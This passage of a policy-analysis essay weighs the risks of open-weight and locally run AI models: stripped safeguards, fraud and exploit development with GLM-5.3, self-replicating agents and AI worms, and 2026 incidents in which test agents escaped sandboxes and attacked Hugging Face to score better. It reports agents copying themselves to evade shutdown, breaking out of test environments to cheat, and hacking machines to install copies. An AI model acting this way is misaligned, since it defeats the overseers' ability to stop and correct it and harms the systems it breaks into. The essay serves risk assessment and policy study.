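| Watching use | The provider can scan requests and answers for signs of crime | The provider sees nothing |
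| Refusing | The model's training makes it refuse, and separate filters block what it misses | The filters stay behind, and the owner can train the refusals away |
| Banning | The provider can close an account | There is no account |
| Fixing | A change reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdrawing | The provider can switch the model off | The developer can only take down the download page |

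Taking down a model's download page achieves little after the first few days. The page for Z.ai's model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 442,064 downloads and mentions no check on who is downloading. One person or automated system can fetch the files many times, so fewer people may have copies than the figure suggests, but a few hundred surviving copies would be enough to defeat a recall.

Providers' control is far from perfect. The security writer Joshua Saxe points to two reports in which Anthropic described criminals and spies using Claude to run large parts of their attacks. Anthropic's monitoring didn't prevent those attacks from starting, but it is why anyone knows about them in such detail. A fair comparison therefore sets a local model against a hosted model whose safeguards sometimes fail.

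Few people can run very large open-weight models at home, so most users rent access from a hosting company. The company could watch for abuse, but some choose not to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) links to two companies that sell access to open-weight models with the refusals removed. The police can find such a company and serve it with a court order, whereas they would first have to find the user if the model ran on a private computer.

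### Marginal risk

None of this shows that a downloadable model makes the world more dangerous. A criminal may already have other tools that work just as well. Marginal risk is the harm that a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and other models already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

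1. Identify the threat: who would do what to whom, and how the model would help.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, after allowing for those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most misuse studies at the time skipped several of these steps. Often, the studies showed that a model would produce harmful material but didn't check whether people could find the same material with a search engine.

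The result depends heavily on the starting point chosen in the second step. Once one capable open-weight model is out, the next adds little, because criminals already have the first. Suppose each of ten releases raises the number of successful attacks to 10% above the level after the previous release. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total would be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original number. A government setting general policy should therefore compare a world with such models to a world without them. A developer deciding about one release can reasonably use the narrower comparison, and people often disagree about open-weight models because they are using different comparisons. According to Zhang, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which had contributions from more than 100 independent experts, also warns that the comparison is hard to make.

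### A fraud campaign

A small gang might send personal messages to thousands of people to try to talk them into transferring money. Gangs did this long before language models existed, and the main cost was labour. If a writer is paid $5 an hour and produces ten convincing letters an hour, each letter costs 50 cents, and 12,700 letters cost $6,350. A 27B model on an RTX 3090 could write 12,700 letters of 300 tokens each in a day, using $2.40 of electricity.

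Hosted models already offered nearly all of that saving, since DeepSeek charges about the same. The local model adds privacy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) raised the concern that criminals could build phishing and fraud tools on their own machines, where no provider can detect and ban them.

Most defences against fraud don't depend on the model's provider, however. Mail services filter messages by sender and volume as well as by wording. Banks can delay unusual payments, for example by holding a first payment to a new recipient for a day, which gives the victim time to reconsider. These defences work equally well whether a person, a hosted model or a local model wrote the message.

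There is little evidence of added harm so far. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, observes that AI able to manipulate people in writing has been widely available for a few years without transforming criminals' operations. In Saxe's reading, reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre all describe AI as mostly improving existing methods. This is only moderately reassuring, because many victims never report fraud and nobody can reliably tell from a letter which model wrote it. Long conversations, such as romance scams, may be the more worrying use. These used to occupy a person for weeks per victim, but a local model could carry them on with many people at once.

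### A cyberattack

The second example is a criminal group that wants to break into company networks but has no expert hackers. It needs vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and exploits, which are programs that use those flaws to make the software do something its owner never intended. Finding a vulnerability is often much easier than turning it into a reliable exploit.

The risk is already high. Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can get into any organisation it chooses with traditional methods. Defences are often poor, and the weaknesses Saxe lists are mundane, such as outdated software and accounts protected by only a password. A model therefore helps a state's intelligence service least, and is most useful to people who have a motive but lack the skill or the time.

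Repeated attempts also work unusually well for developing exploits, because an attacker can test each one on a spare machine running the same software. This gives the scaffold an almost perfect verifier, so single-attempt scores understate how well a weaker model can develop exploits.

### GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they would have a head start before similar models reached everyone else. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

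Open-weight models were then some months behind closed ones in hacking ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks against simulated networks, a lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, later outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests.

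On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Because of the model's capabilities, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and in the meantime gave access to chosen security partners. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed the release of weights for safety reasons.

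Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is built into the weights. The screening and monitoring systems are separate software, which someone who runs the model privately can leave out. The two-week delay was also a one-time measure, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for as long as they use the companies' strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks is enough for partners to find some serious flaws and perhaps write fixes, but not for most of the world to install them.

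Several organisations tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were released. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the Claude models with safeguards in place.

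Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to hosted models, and it would gain if customers or governments came to regard open-weight rivals as dangerous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave a public warning about such models three days after the announcement, has the same interest. This is a good reason to look for other evidence, and there is some:

- The security company Irregular ran 13 simulated attacks with several stages each. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
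- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice that of its predecessor, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.
- Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show it well behind Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at building exploits, even though it does so well at finding flaws.

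Anthropic's main finding is therefore believable. An open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, while frontier models advanced further. That level of capability still has limits. Building an exploit is only one stage of a longer attack, and ten of the 13 longer attacks in Irregular's tests failed every time.

### Whether it fits on a personal computer

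GLM-5.3 is too large to run on an ordinary personal computer. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which SemiAnalysis counts at about 753 billion parameters. A hobbyist's guide to the earlier model, *GLM-5.2*, estimates that running the model at 4 bits takes about 476 GB of memory, or 15 RTX 5090 graphics cards. At 2 bits, the model needs about 241 GB and just fits on the largest Mac Studio desktops, where it writes roughly three to nine tokens per second.

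The smaller Flash version is closer to what a personal computer can run. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active for each token. *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF* lists files of about 180 GiB at 4 bits and 109 GiB at 2 bits. The 2-bit file fits on a small computer with 128 GB of shared memory, such as the Strix Halo machine that runs Qwen3.8 Flash-Next at 68.8 tokens per second. Even at 2 bits, GLM-5.3-Flash reads nearly twice as many bytes per token as Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, so it could run at just under 40 tokens per second on the same machine.

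The Flash version is itself dangerous, at least when Z.ai runs it. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, reports that in Anthropic's tests the Flash version built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Z.ai gives an average cost of $0.045 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, so the attack cost about 450 times as much as an average task. If a home machine needed half an hour for such a task, an attack on that scale would take it more than nine days. That delay wouldn't stop a patient criminal, but a 2-bit copy also makes more mistakes than the version on Z.ai's servers, and nobody has published a comparable test of one.

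Models that fit on a single gaming card are further behind. Hacking involves a lot of command-line work, which Terminal-Bench tests. Z.ai reports a score of 28.3% for GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B scores 5.6% on the newer edition of the benchmark used by Artificial Analysis. The two figures may come from different set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. On Epoch's general index, models of this size trail the frontier by about a year. If the same lag holds for hacking, a gaming computer will be able to run a model comparable to Mythos Preview around April 2027. The lag could easily be longer, because small models do worst on the long tasks that a real attack requires.

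Small models' weakness at hacking may also not last. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but no bigger. According to eWeek, Z.ai said that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of the same base model. A developer could train a small model in the same way, though how much a 27B model would gain is unknown.

For now, a criminal who wants to run GLM-5.3 at full quality has to rent or buy servers. That costs money and creates records, though a gang that already makes money from extortion can afford it. The evidence about GLM-5.3 strongly supports concern about open-weight models, but only indirectly supports concern about models that run on a personal computer.

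### Did the attacks come?

In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of open-weight models. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. There would have been more attacks, but Lambert thought this would have been an existing problem speeding up. The warnings had effectively become a prediction that people could check, and Lambert expected it to prove wrong.

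A wave of critical vulnerabilities was then disclosed in October, including PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service that many companies use to store code. Reports of hacks also rose, and some people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, while the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was dealing with a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert still largely stood by the earlier argument, but wrote "I'm nervous about it" and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software.

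A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. When a defender finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, the count of disclosed vulnerabilities rises and the software gets safer. But the fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against everyone who hasn't updated. Lambert noted that emergency responders were strained but took this as a sign that the system was working. The cryptocurrency theft is weak evidence either way, because that industry had a long history of large thefts before these models existed.

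An attacker also has to get an exploit to its victims. Lambert cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to lure people to the site, pick out valuable files and turn them into money, all without getting caught. Each of these steps is feasible, but each also gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

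Saxe argues that defenders can win this race if they have the same tools, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, so they can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. Saxe adds that defenders, who are losing at present, have more to gain from AI than skilled attackers who already succeed without it. Zhang raises the usual objection that an attacker needs only one opening while a defender has to close all of them, and cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

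The risk depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose that defenders use a frontier model to find a flaw and release a fix at once, 20 weeks before an open-weight model could find the same flaw. A company that updates within four weeks is safe, but a clinic that updates once a year could be exposed for up to 32 weeks. A large software company has the advantages Saxe describes, while the clinic doesn't control the software it uses and has no spare computing power. Wide access to good models could therefore make the best-defended organisations safer and the worst-defended ones easier to attack, and attackers can choose which to target.

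Saxe's argument also supports wide access to hosted models better than it supports open weights. Defenders can mostly work under a provider's monitoring, which attackers have a strong reason to avoid, and Saxe wants providers to keep watching for abuse and to respond quickly. In another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that private models could let criminals manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help attackers too, but thinks it would be more dangerous for companies everywhere to come to depend on models under the Chinese government's influence. This argument is about who publishes the weights, so someone could accept it and still think that publishing them increases cybercrime.

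Lambert thinks open-weight models help balance attack and defence. A security team may have good reason to want one if it has confidential code that it can't send to another company, or legitimate work that a hosted model refuses to do. An assessment of the risk should include these benefits, though nobody has yet measured them against the harm.

### Tracing an attack to a model

At least one real attack has involved an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software called LAMEHUG that attackers had emailed to government officials. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. The software sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, and ran the commands the model returned. The model was on a hosting company's servers, not on the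 attackers' or victims' computers.

The language model added little to the risk from LAMEHUG, because it wrote routine commands for gathering information and copying documents that a competent programmer could have written in advance. Axios reported in June 2026 that AI-made exploits found in real attacks were still poor. But those reports came before GLM-5.3, and Lambert's account of October's incidents doesn't link any of them to a particular model.

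The lack of traced attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Investigators could connect LAMEHUG to a model because the malware contained the requests it sent to the model's host. If a criminal writes an exploit with a model at home and sends only the exploit, the victim has no evidence of the model. If the model is hosted, the provider may have records. Public reports will therefore tend to make hosted models look like the main source of AI-assisted crime, even if criminals have mostly moved to models on their own computers.

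A better test would measure outcomes that don't depend on identifying the model, such as how soon attacks begin after a flaw is disclosed, and whether small organisations suffer more of the sophisticated break-ins that used to require experts. If neither changed in the year after GLM-5.3, Lambert's first view would look right, but two months is too short to tell.

### Biology

Waiting for evidence of harm is more reasonable for hacking than for biological weapons. Software makers can fix a flaw in days, and most attacks do limited damage, so society can learn from the early ones. A single engineered disease could kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it. Developers therefore have to estimate that risk before release, from test results alone.

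In 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could achieve by retraining its open-weight gpt-oss models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to do as well as possible on tasks related to making biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking contests. They then compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models. This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, because a determined owner can remove refusals.

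The retrained model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both areas. But on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, it was only 1.2 percentage points behind, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had similar scores, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models without advancing the frontier much, and OpenAI released it.

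At 4 bits per parameter, the study's 120-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB, which fits easily on a desktop with 128 GB of shared memory. The study therefore shows that by August 2025 a model that people could run on their own computers could answer written questions about laboratory work at close to an expert's level. It doesn't show that a novice with the model could do the work, which also requires carrying out long physical procedures, obtaining materials and recognising one's own mistakes.

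The study found a small marginal risk partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published models of similar ability. It also measured the danger against a hosted model that better ones have since replaced. Each later release needs its own study, and the method works only if the developer can retrain the model about as well as a future attacker could.

According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developer of a hosted model can filter and monitor its use, but the report notes that users of open-weight models can remove safeguards and work unmonitored, and that developers can't recall the weights. Restricting a release would be one of the strongest safeguards, but by Zhang's account of the report, current tests don't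 give enough confidence to decide when to do so. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

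## AI agents that run and copy themselves on ordinary computers

The fourth premise also covers harm that nobody directs. An agent could keep running after its owner wanted it to stop, install copies of itself on other people's computers, and pursue a task without supervision. In 2026 researchers showed that a 27B model can break into a computer and start a working copy of itself there, but they had told it to do so and made the computer easy to enter. The agents that did escape their limits that year came from frontier laboratories, not home computers.

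### What an uncontrolled agent would need

To spread, an agent would need its own weights, other computers to run on, the skill to install itself on them, money or stolen resources, and a way to avoid being shut down. A small open-weight model makes some of this much easier.

| What the agent needs | Frontier model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | It must steal them from a company's protected servers | Anyone can download them |
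| Other computers | Data-centre servers, often with several cards per copy | One computer with a good graphics card |
| Installation | A specialised set-up | Free software and a file of about 17 GB |
| Money or theft | Expensive hardware to rent or hijack | One cheaper card, or somebody else's electricity |
| Avoiding shutdown | The developer can switch off the original | No company can switch it off, but the computer's owner can |

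The biggest change is in getting the weights, which can be downloaded without stealing them. A 17 GB model takes about 23 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Finding computers gets only somewhat easier, because most personal computers have no suitable graphics card and home routers normally block connections that start from outside. Hiding hardly gets easier, because a model running at full speed makes the fans loud, slows down games and uses $2.40 of electricity a day, which adds about $70 to the monthly bill.

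A local model is also worse at every step that takes skill. As an invented example, suppose a frontier agent has a 60% chance of completing each of the five steps. It completes all five 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). If a local model is certain to complete the first and third steps but has only a 40% chance on each of the other three, it completes all five 6.4% of the time (0.4³). A small model's weakness can therefore cancel out the advantage of its small size.

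### Copying in a prepared laboratory

The first widely discussed experiments came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, gave two open-weight models a scaffold with command-line access. They told each agent to replicate itself on the same device and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5 72B in nine. In one of the failures, the agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down its own model.

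Pan and colleagues first saw 4-bit versions of the models copy themselves between two computers with mid-range graphics cards. For safety, they ran the repeated trials on an isolated server with eight data-centre cards.

Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 models, with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The agent had to log in to a service, obtain a new virtual machine, move its files there and start both the model and the scaffold. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5 32B and a 123B model from the French company Mistral each succeeded in seven trials. Qwen2.5 14B, one of the smallest models to succeed, did so in three. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. At 4 bits, a 14B model takes up about 7 GB, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card, although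 the virtual machine in the test had an 80 GB card.

However, copying files in a prepared environment is much easier than surviving on the internet. The instructions in the 2025 experiment included the login details, and the agent's folder already contained the weights and the agent's code. The researchers left some required software off the installation list, so the agent had to find and fix a few faults, but nobody was trying to keep it out or remove it afterwards. The experiments show only that a 14B model can do a job that would be fairly routine for a system administrator.

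In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven frontier models on some of the harder parts of self-replication. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 20 kinds of task covering four abilities: obtaining weights, installing a copy on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computers. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, because a model could meet it with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt, if the attempts are independent, and an agent in the real world may not get ten attempts.

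All the models failed a test in which they had to fake a photograph and identity document to pass a financial company's checks. They also struggled to steal weights with realistic protection and to set up copies that would keep running. A local model on a stolen computer doesn't need to open an account, and it doesn't need to steal its weights because they are public. Setting up copies that keep running is still a problem for it.

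According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time on 11 of the 20 kinds of task by the summer of 2025. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the top models were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to them.

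### Breaking in first

The Fudan agents had permission to use the new machine. In May 2026 Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, took that permission away. The agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to get a password, log in to the computer behind the site, and install a working copy there. Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, left out runs in which the model refused the task:

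| Model | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0 of 25 runs | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Qwen3.6 27B refused in 11 further runs, though an owner could train it not to refuse.

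In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6 27B on one rented machine and gave it a single instruction. It broke into a second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to a fourth. The machines were on three continents, each of the three targets had a different security flaw, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

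The targets were easy because each had one simple planted flaw and no defences. The website also gave access to a password for the whole computer, which real sites rarely do, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The small models ran on 80 GB data-centre cards, so the experiment doesn't show how well a compressed copy would do on a gaming card. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic.

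Whether such an agent would spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it:

average new copies = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt.

The population grows only if this average is above one. At the laboratory success rate of 33%, four attempts per copy would be enough. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, so the population would grow if more than about 0.4% of them succeeded. The real success rate is unknown and could easily be lower than that, since few computers on the internet have both a suitable card and a flaw that a small model can exploit, and every failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice.

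*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right fixes stops them. The worm in this study used an open-weight model to devise an attack for each machine, and it reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 in seven days. Infected devices too weak to run the model could send their requests to stronger ones, so only some of the computers need a graphics card.

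Every machine on that network had at least one planted flaw, and none had defensive software. The model ran on a card with 80 GB of memory, two and a half times as much as an RTX 5090 has. Even so, only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, mostly because it wrote faulty attack code. Guan and colleagues made up for some of its weaknesses with a carefully designed scaffold that included ready-made tools for copying the worm. Their results are therefore better evidence of what a skilled person could build than of what a model would do on its own. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

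Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might soon spread through televisions and household appliances. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the company ran controlled experiments on cheap Android TV boxes with several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last two are far too large to run on such a box. The experiments didn't show a fully autonomous worm operating outside the laboratory. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considered the threat less new than it seems.

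A population of self-copying agents could adapt if the copies varied and the more successful ones spread further, but identical copies wouldn't improve just by becoming more numerous. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) showed that small language models can evolve in this way when they copy their weights with random changes. Hintze also tested models that reproduce by training a new model on their own output, and concluded that this method is still too difficult and expensive for large models.

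### How large a population?

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, analysed what it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. It found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to a large scale if nobody stopped the first ones. They could earn money through fraud, spend it on computing power and spread out so that authorities would struggle to find them all. This finding is not a forecast that they would do so. Even a large population of agents could have far less computing power than the companies and governments that would be trying to shut it down.

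The number of home computers needed to match a data centre depends on the work. Take a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 cards. Each performs about 989 trillion operations a second and reads its memory at 3.35 TB a second, compared with 209.5 trillion and 1.792 TB for an RTX 5090. To match the data centre's arithmetic would take

100,000 × 989 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 472,000 gaming cards,

and to match its memory speed, which matters more when each card writes one answer at a time, would take

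100,000 × 3.35 ÷ 1.792 ≈ 187,000.

If the agents could use each card for only eight hours a day, they would need three times as many, or about 560,000 to 1.4 million. If only one infected computer in 20 had such a card, they would have to infect 11 to 28 million computers, far more than WannaCry did. A few thousand cards is more plausible. Under the same assumptions, a worm that infected 300,000 computers would have 15,000 cards, with about 5,000 working at any moment.

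Those cards still couldn't do everything that a data centre can, because the links between them are slow. When many machines train one model together, they have to keep combining their adjustments to its parameters. For a 27B model at 16 bits, one full set of adjustments is 54 GB. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second needs six hours to send it, while a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second needs about one second. In a training run with 100,000 such exchanges, the uploads alone would take 68 years. If a method that exchanges data less often cut the traffic by a factor of 500, the uploads would take about 50 days, though each machine would still need enough memory to do its share of the training.

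Running one large model across many homes is also slow, because each token has to pass through every card in turn. GLM-5.3 needs about 15 gaming cards at 4 bits. If each card is in a different home and every hop takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes 0.45 seconds, so the model writes about two tokens per second in any one conversation. A network of hijacked home computers would therefore do better running a separate small model on each. This setup suits jobs that divide easily, such as sending fraudulent letters, but not building a more capable model.

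### Who would start it

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that locks people's files and demands payment). The program, PromptLock, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write scripts as it ran, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. PromptLock used a locally run copy of the model, whereas LAMEHUG had relied on a hosting company's servers.

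ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The program turned out to be a research prototype that the doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues had built to show that language models could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The case provides little evidence about agents acting on their own, because people wrote the program and its instructions.

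An agent might also copy itself without being asked. In one of their 2025 tests, Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover that someone planned to shut them down. Some copied themselves elsewhere before that could happen. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put agents in charge of services on a realistic group of servers, with goals such as balancing the load or keeping a service running. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study tried to replicate under pressure. However, human operators also often start more copies of a busy service, so many of these attempts may have been ordinary engineering.

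Air and colleagues also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. On this evidence, a self-copying agent is more likely to spread because a person deliberately released it than because a local model began copying itself unprompted. But an agent could also spread as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and side effects of this kind caused a good deal of trouble in 2026.

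### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many open-weight models. They were looking for a way to do better on the test. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The main findings from METR, one of the two firms, were that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had no permission to use (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

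Anthropic reported other cases in which its agents had escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documents dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that assessment. AISI had a similar problem during one of its own hacking tests. SecurityBrief UK reported that agents contacted real people and tried to persuade them to run malicious code, and that some broke the rules even when they had a permitted way to solve the task.

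Many AI safety researchers saw these incidents as failures of alignment, meaning that the agents had learned to pursue goals their developers didn't want. They expected the problem to get worse as agents became better at hiding their reasoning. Security specialists mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) mostly side with the security specialists. They think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that additional work on control would help more than the same amount of work on alignment. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They prefer to deal with specific dangers, and consider hacking an urgent one now.

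Kapoor and Narayanan find it somewhat reassuring that the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which gave society a warning. They admit, though, that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their reading is less reassuring about local models, because if control matters more than alignment, safety depends on whoever runs the agent, and a hobbyist has no security team. Kapoor and Narayanan want to hold companies liable for their agents and set standards for how companies organise safety, but neither measure has much effect on a private person running a downloaded model.

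### Local models as the source

For now, an agent is more likely to get out of control at a frontier laboratory than on a personal computer. Laboratories run the most capable agents, in large numbers, on hard tasks that reward finding a way round obstacles. Their agents are also better at the skills involved, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. If local models trail the frontier by about a year in this area too, a gaming computer could run an agent as capable as those in the July incident by mid-2027, though the lag could well be longer.

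The lack of reported incidents with local models is weak evidence that none have happened. A large outbreak would be harder to miss, because security companies constantly look for unfamiliar malicious software. ESET found PromptLock even though it was only a prototype.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, but OpenAI could end it by switching off the agents because they needed its servers. If agents used a local model instead, the owners of infected computers would have to find and remove the copies one by one.

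A frontier agent that escaped its developer's control could also break into computers and install local models on them. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did this with a Qwen model, which then ran without any connection to Anthropic. The local models would keep running after the developer shut down the frontier agent, though they would be less capable than it was.

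## Restricting chips, training and the release of weights

Most controls on AI apply to the companies that train models, the data-centre chips they use, or the services through which they sell access. The fifth premise, that such controls miss local models, is largely true of models people have already downloaded but less true of future ones, because developers have to train each new local model in a data centre, usually with help from a larger model, and governments can regulate both.

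### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold to define a frontier model.

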